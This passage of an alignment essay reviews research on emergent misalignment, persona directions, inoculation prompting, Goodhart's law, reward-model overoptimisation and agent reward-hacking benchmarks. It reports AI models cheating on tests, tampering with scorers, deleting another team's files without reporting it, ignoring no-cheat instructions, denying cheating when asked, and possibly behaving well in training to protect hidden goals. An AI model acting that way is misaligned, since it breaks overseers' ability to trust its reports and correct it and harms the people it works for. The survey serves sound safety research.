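Other teams found similar structure in smaller models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work by Chen and colleagues, who found separate directions for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination. These directions predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality. The review also covers work by Soligo and colleagues, who trained models on either bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports and found that the directions associated with misalignment were highly correlated. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models also share the locations of some components involved in misalignment, and that activity at those locations is partly interchangeable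 between models.

Nadaf looked for the character before any bad training. He gave the Qwen model the same response twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one, so any difference in the model's activity on the response had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, lay largely along the same few directions.

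Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activity, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the experiment didn't separate the general character from that behaviour.

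Nadaf's model had already been through post-training, so the character might have come from there. Two other studies point to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four open-weight models that could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

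*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length. It also found only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature. The causal experiments are hard to dismiss, but they don't establish that every case works in the same way.

### Why the narrow lesson is harder

A model could have learned only to write insecure code. This may be harder to learn than a shift in general character, even though it looks like a smaller change. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Turner and colleagues found that training reduces errors faster and further when it shifts the model's general character than when it teaches only the narrow behaviour. Common fine-tuning methods can shift the character by adding one fixed pattern to the model's activity, whatever the subject. If the pattern for a malicious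 character already exists, the training only has to strengthen it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training toward a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no good alternative that fitted the training examples equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. One may still exist, but ordinary training evidently doesn't find it easily.

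In reinforcement learning, a model receives only a score for each of its own answers. Wang and colleagues used it to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and o3-mini too became broadly misaligned. A score carries far less information than a worked example, so they infer that the broad change is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. After this training, o3-mini sometimes referred in its private reasoning to playing a "bad boy" persona.

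The reasoning in the window example suggests why. "Be malicious" is a shorter rule than "be malicious when writing code". If all the training examples involve code, the extra condition makes the rule longer without improving any prediction, so training selects the shorter rule.

If so, mixing in ordinary helpful conversations should favor learning the condition. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when it was instructed to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

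In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Adding the safe recipes had taught the model to misbehave only in contexts related to the sea, so its answers to unrelated questions showed no sign of misalignment.

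### Changing what an example implies

If a model learns from what an example implies about the Assistant, developers can change what it learns by changing the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these normally picks up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out at test time, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They think the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to make it a general habit.

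The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. When the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but was far less hostile elsewhere. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention any flaw in the code did not have this effect.

In an experiment from a separate paper by Wichers and colleagues (2025), also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, the scoring favoured answers that were both playful and brief, though only playfulness was wanted. Asking for brevity during training removed nearly all of the unwanted brevity and left the model almost as playful as before. A developer who knows that raters favour confident answers could likewise ask for confidence during training, so that it doesn't become a habit. But the developer has to know about the bias first, and the most harmful biases may be ones nobody has noticed.

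Even a well-chosen training instruction can later trigger the trained behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, preceded by an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, which shares most of the original's words.

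### Natural helpfulness, natural values or a natural villain?

Insecure code, bad medical advice and admiration for tyrants have little in common except that people disapprove of them. The fact that a model groups them together is good evidence that it has some general representation of what people consider bad. It is weaker evidence that the model represents what people value. Stock villains do harm in every domain, so a model can learn that kind of character without learning how people weigh honesty against kindness or what they would want after more thought.

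Even "bad character" may be several concepts. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, and models trained on wrong advice gave more harmful recommendations.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically by fine-tuning eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored each change as a share of the greatest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual design may have limited what the fine-tuning could reach. In Gemma-4-31B, deception rose by 0.425 and no other behaviour rose by more than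 0.07, though deception was already common before fine-tuning, so its score is a share of a smaller remaining range. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

In Gemma-4-31B, the vices clearly didn't appear together, as they would be expected to if the model had learned a single natural concept of a villain. Chen and colleagues' separate directions for evil and sycophancy are also evidence against a single concept, although the two tend to shift together during fine-tuning. The results fit a family of overlapping bad characters better, but that doesn't easily explain a finding by Tan and colleagues. They produced emergent misalignment by training a model on tastes that are unpopular but not malicious, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

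The most relevant result for helpfulness is that the misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues took the model they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment from around 15% to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Perhaps the examples moved the model along one broad scale from bad to good. But post-training had already made a helpful Assistant the default, so the examples may only have restored that default. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that very fast recovery in its own experiments was mostly an effect of response length. Neither account requires helpfulness to be natural for a learner that never had the Assistant as its default.

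These results again come only from models trained on human text. But they show that when a narrow set of examples fits characters a language model already has, training tends to select one of those characters, including traits that don't appear in the examples.

### Models that reason about their own training

Wentworth's window depends on the rating process being hard to learn. That was a reasonable assumption about a system that learns only from ratings, but current language models also learn from a great deal of text about how developers train such models.

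Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that a current model applies such knowledge to itself. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about whether training would reinforce what it was about to do. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it factored this into its decision. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit the behaviour.

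Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of earlier habits of working out what earns a reward. If so, training on scores had already taught the model to attend to the scoring.

In the window example, the rating process took 1,000 more bits to specify than human values because the model had to learn it from the ratings. If the model already represents most of it, specifying the process takes far fewer extra bits. With 100 extra bits, the window closes after about 1,800 ratings. With 10, it never opens, because the rating process becomes the better explanation before human values do better than guessing.

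GLM-5.3's reasoning doesn't show that predicting raters' judgments has become that easy. A model can know that training reinforces rewarded actions and still be wrong about what a particular group of raters will reward. For example, OpenAI describes tests in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model may recognise that such a test is about alignment and still wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for always following instructions. But this mistake doesn't bring the model any closer to human values, because always following instructions is just another nearby concept.

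This kind of reasoning also affects whether a system keeps the concept it has. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well throughout training to keep training from changing its goals, and pursue them afterwards. An early mistake about which concept the developers meant could then become very hard to correct.

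### The concepts that compete

Each of the three targets has nearby concepts that would earn the same ratings on most examples. For each pair, the table gives a case in which the two concepts would lead to different behaviour.

| Intended concept | Nearby concept | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Literal compliance | Told to make a program pass its tests, the system deletes the tests |
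| Instruction-following | Obeying everyone | A user asks for something the system's principal has forbidden |
| Instruction-following | Pleasing the rater | The task has failed, and the system writes a convincing report of success |
| Helpfulness | Pleasing the user | A user is about to put their savings into a hopeless business and wants encouragement |
| Human values | Approved opinions | Most raters share a moral mistake, as most people once did about slavery |
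| Human values | One culture's norms | Raters think less of an adult who lets her parents choose her career |

Literal compliance is the easiest of these nearby concepts to rule out. If it differs from what the principal meant in one request out of 50, a set of 10,000 requests contains about 200 cases where the two differ, and the principal can usually recognise them. Developers can also write more such cases, since people mostly agree about what an instruction like "make the tests pass" means.

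Approved opinions are much harder to rule out as the concept a model has learned. If the raters share a moral mistake, none of their ratings will contradict it, and collecting more ratings from the same people makes the problem worse. A developer could add examples that correct the mistake only by already knowing better than the raters. Hiring raters from many countries would make the model less likely to learn one culture's norms, but an average over cultures isn't what people value either. Mazeika and colleagues found that most models' policy preferences cluster in one part of the political range. Learning either approved opinions or one culture's norms would produce this clustering, so the finding doesn't show which is responsible.

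A model could learn to please the rater instead of learning any of the three targets, and by definition no rating can count against this. The remedy is to make raters harder to fool, so that the only way to please them is to do the job. Automatic checks remove the human rater, but the model may then learn to pass the check instead of doing the job. Wang and colleagues studied models trained to cheat on real coding problems. They found no broad, villainous misalignment, but the models deceived people more and were more likely to sabotage oversight.

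Instruction-following therefore has an advantage at this stage, at least for tasks whose results the principal can judge. This advantage comes from the principal being able to supply counterexamples, so it would exist even if instruction-following were no more natural a concept than human values.

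## Whether the concepts hold together under strong optimisation

Even if a model's concept of helpfulness agrees with its developers' concept on every example anyone has checked, the two may differ in other cases. A system that searches hard for the highest-scoring answer is likely to find those cases, because an answer that scores well for the wrong reason can outscore one that is actually helpful. Similarly, a school that wants educated pupils and a school that wants good exam results will teach in much the same way, but if the exam paper leaks, only the second has a reason to drill pupils on its questions.

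### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways that optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal it stands for, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the measure partly selects for luck. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will pass over shorter players who are better. In extremal Goodhart, the search goes beyond the range where the measure tracks the goal. A coach who drafted the tallest person in history might get someone whose height comes from an illness that makes running impossible. In causal Goodhart,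 raising the measure does nothing for the goal, as when the coach hands out thick-soled shoes. In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure.

The extremal form is the main threat to a concept that works well in everyday use. It is harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change can be sudden, with no sign of it in ordinary cases.

### Satisfaction and later success

Suppose a model can write many answers to a request for advice. Each answer has two scores, one for how satisfied the user would be today and one for how well things would go for the user over the following year. Both scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For ordinary answers, either score could be taken as a measure of helpfulness.

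If the model writes 1,000 answers and picks the most satisfying one, its satisfaction score will be about 3.24 on average. Its expected later success is

0.9 × 3.24 ≈ 2.92

The best answer for later success would score about 3.24 on that measure. The same answer ranks first on both measures only a little over a third of the time. But the loss is small, and the chosen answer is far better than an average one.

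Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is flattery. It tells users their plan is brilliant, so it scores 5 for satisfaction, but it scores −2 for later success because they go ahead with the plan. The correlation over all answers drops only to 0.88, and a developer who checked 100 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no flattery. The table shows the expected later success of the most satisfying answer.

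| Number of candidates | Without flattery | With flattery in one answer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | −0.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | −2.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flattery, and if one is, it is nearly always selected. Searching through more candidates helps the user at first and then harms them, even though the two measures haven't changed.

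*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a more general account of when this happens, treating the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the distribution of errors has a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are common enough that the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. In the example, the flattering answers are the ones with huge errors.

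Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents doesn't guarantee that two learners' concepts will still agree under strong optimisation, because it limits error only on average. Suppose two learners disagree about whether an answer is helpful in one case out of 1,000. Someone who knows one learner's verdict has at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the other's. That is a very close match by the theorem's standards, but a system that optimises one learner's concept may end up choosing almost entirely from the cases where the two disagree.

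### Optimising a learned reward

Developers who train on human ratings often use a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before quality drops. Human ratings are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its judgments, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's scores.

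They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other was reinforcement learning. In both cases true quality rose at first and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising. These formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. Specifically, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α reflects how much optimisation helps at the start, and β reflects how strongly the harm grows. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results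 up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score, only more slowly.

Both the judge and the learner were neural networks, so the study is a fairly direct test of whether two learners' concepts of a good answer still agree under strong optimisation. They diverged, even after 90,000 examples. The gap is probably wider in practice, because human raters also misjudge what they want, which the experiment did not include. The study used models from the GPT-3 family, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods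 that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The achievable gain in true quality grew roughly in proportion to

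√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. By this formula, a developer with 1,000 comparisons who wanted to double the gain would need 1,000⁴ of them, or a trillion. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than that figure suggests. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and on that version a million comparisons would do. Either way, collecting more ratings of ordinary answers is an inefficient way to find out what people would think of extraordinary ones.

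### Agents that cheat

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, so it can change the files that determine its score as well as write a flattering answer. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, published results for 20 current models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

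| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures measure what agents do, which is the subject of the last of the three claims about concepts. They are weak evidence about whether the models share a concept of helpfulness, since all of these models could presumably explain why deleting another team's files is unhelpful. Models from the same developer also differ widely, with Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Differences in post-training are the most likely reason, though the tracker can't confirm this.

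A low score may mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is acting on a concept of helpfulness, but the model may instead have learned a narrower rule against tampering, or it may recognise this kind of test. Avoiding cheating is also not the same as serving someone's aims, since an agent could leave every scorer alone and still flatter its users. Gray Swan measures sycophancy separately, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that benchmark. The order of the leading models is uncertain too. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

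Cheating may return on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that post-training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. One would expect this if "do the task" and "pass the check" lead to the same action on easy problems but different actions on hard ones.

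Whether agents cheat depends as much on the setting as on the difficulty of the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

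Reading a teammate's work probably did not change an agent's concept of helpfulness. The agent may have taken the cheat as evidence of what the task's owner would tolerate, or as an example to continue, much as a conversation can pull a model out of the Assistant persona. But it would be strange to conclude from the word "rejected" that the owner would tolerate cheating.

### Is helpfulness one concept to begin with?

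A concept might fail under strong optimisation because it was several concepts to begin with. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in practice. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgment. A Claude model then labelled the values in each answer, counting as a value any consideration of what is good or important that seemed to guide the answer.

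It produced 3,307 different labels. Many depended on the subject of the conversation. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Three quarters of the labels each made up less than 0.04% of all occurrences.

Some of the 3,307 labels are clearly related, such as "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy", so they aren't evidence of 3,307 separate concepts. Huang and colleagues grouped similar labels into five broad families. Five labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) accounted for nearly 24% of all label occurrences. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and was among the most stable values across tasks.

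The stability of the label is weak evidence for a single concept of helpfulness, because "helpful" fits almost any competent answer, whether it fixes a spreadsheet or comforts a widow. The labelling model was also trained to be a helpful assistant, so it may apply the word more readily than a person would. The label was only relatively stable, with a coefficient of variation of 1.30, which means that the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks was larger than the mean. The data also come from ordinary use, where different concepts of helpfulness would mostly apply to the same answers.

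Post-training can also hide how much people disagree about values. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current instruction tuning narrows the range of views a model expresses. Tuned models matched the spread of human answers less closely than base models. They were also harder to steer towards a particular person's judgment, and they tended to repeat a few answers to questions with many good ones.

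A small calculation shows how optimisation can cause this. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a moral question and 40% would answer no, and each rater approves only of answers that match their own. A model that reproduces the human spread says yes 60% of the time and wins approval in

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of cases. A model that always says yes wins approval in 60%. Training for approval therefore removes the minority's answer, even if the model still represents it.

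Models can be trained to follow instructions without this loss. Sorensen trained models to infer and reproduce varied human answers across more than 40 datasets, which improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. Sorensen also found that short descriptions of people's values kept over 70% of the information that helps predict their ratings, and that grouping people by these descriptions predicted ratings much better than grouping them by demographics. So the differences between people are structured, and a model that averaged them away would lose some of the information it needs to represent human values.

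### How each target splits

Weak optimisation can hide a disagreement that strong optimisation exposes. Suppose Ana and Ben each score six possible futures. Ana gives them 10, 9, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and Ben gives them 8, 9, 10, 0, 0 and 0. Their scores have a correlation of 0.97, and a system that only has to avoid the bad futures can serve both of them. A system that looks for the single best future cannot give both of them their favourite. Here it could choose the future that both score 9, but with more options their favourites may be much further apart, and there may be no compromise that either would be happy with.

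Idealised values have the same problem within one person. Suppose someone cares about people staying alive. Every person so far has had one body and one stream of experience, so it has never mattered which of these the value was about. It would matter if technology could copy a mind and switch off the original, because the copied person would survive in one sense but not the other. More reflection might settle the question, but the answer might depend on which cases were considered first. A system that searches among futures very unlike the present would constantly face such questions, and there may be no fact about the person holding the value that answers them.

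Helpfulness can mean pleasing people now or serving them later, and the two differ in the example of the flattering answer. Ideas of helpfulness can also differ on how much the helper should take on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 9.1% as sycophancy and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to notice and complain about an agent that does too much than about one that praises them. But they suggest that agents trying to help commonly go wrong by doing things nobody asked for.

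Following an instruction can mean at least three things, as the case of the shared file store shows. On the literal reading, the agent should free up space, and deleting another team's files does that. On the intended reading, it should delete only files that nobody needs. On the endorsed reading, it should do what the principal would approve of after seeing all the consequences, which might be to delete nothing and buy more storage. The same action satisfies all three readings while the store is full of obvious rubbish, but the readings call for different actions if the rubbish is gone and more space is still needed.

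Real agents sometimes circumvent explicit instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and said that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models passed some tasks by cheating despite this warning, and four cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. A search for loopholes would produce this shift, but the study doesn't show whether the models misunderstood the instruction or ignored it.

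In some cases the agents clearly understood the instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their reasoning. Such an agent has the concept it needs, and something else is causing it to cheat.

Of the three targets, instruction-following probably holds together best on limited tasks, where the principal can look at the deleted files and say they didn't mean that. On larger tasks, the system has to rely more on the endorsed reading, which has the same problems as the principal's values.

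### Optimising less, checking more and better concepts

One reply is that developers don't have to optimise so hard. In the flattery example, a developer who stopped at 100 candidates would get most of the benefit and little of the harm. A system could also pick at random from the top tenth of its candidates instead of taking the best one. Only about 1% of that top tenth is flattery, so the expected later success stays at about 1.5 however large the pool becomes. This works because flattery is rare among the candidates. If a tenth of all candidates were flattery, they would make up nearly all of the top tenth.

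Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better quality for a given distance. It is hard to know where to stop, because finding the point where true quality peaks requires measuring true quality. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require this measurement, in which the permitted divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They derive the rule from a simplified mathematical model, and their experiments tested the resulting scaling law only with an artificial judge, not with human preferences. Developers in a competitive market may also be reluctant to stop early, because it means giving up performance.

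Another reply is that the system can keep checking with its principal. If developers collect new ratings and retrain the reward model k times along the way, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final quality rises by

βd log k

on the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. New ratings catch the answers that the old reward model overrated, so they help most against extremal Goodhart. But a rater who is taken in by flattery will approve of it in every round.

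Checking is also how Herd expects a principal to survive a system's errors, but the principal has to find out about them. Asking the system may not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A principal therefore needs to be able to inspect the work. Better-designed tasks can make that easier. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment removed 88% of the cheating without making the agents less successful.

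The reply closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis is that more capable models will have better concepts. On this view, a good enough judge would recognise that even very satisfying flattery isn't help. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, since larger reward models had a smaller β. They also found that a larger model being optimised did not exploit the reward model more, though they compared only two sizes. They warned that these trends might break down once models could deliberately manipulate their reward, and some agents can now do this by planning how to fool a grader.

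Greater capability improves both the model that judges helpfulness and the search for answers it rates highly, and the outcome may depend on which improves faster. If helpfulness has a clear boundary that capable learners tend to find, the judge should eventually catch up, because its target is fixed. But if helpfulness shades gradually into flattery and overeagerness, each improvement in the search will turn up new borderline cases. One could test this by having two capable models each pick the most helpful answer from 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates, and measuring how quickly their choices diverge as the pool grows. People would have to judge the chosen answers, ideally some months after acting on the advice.
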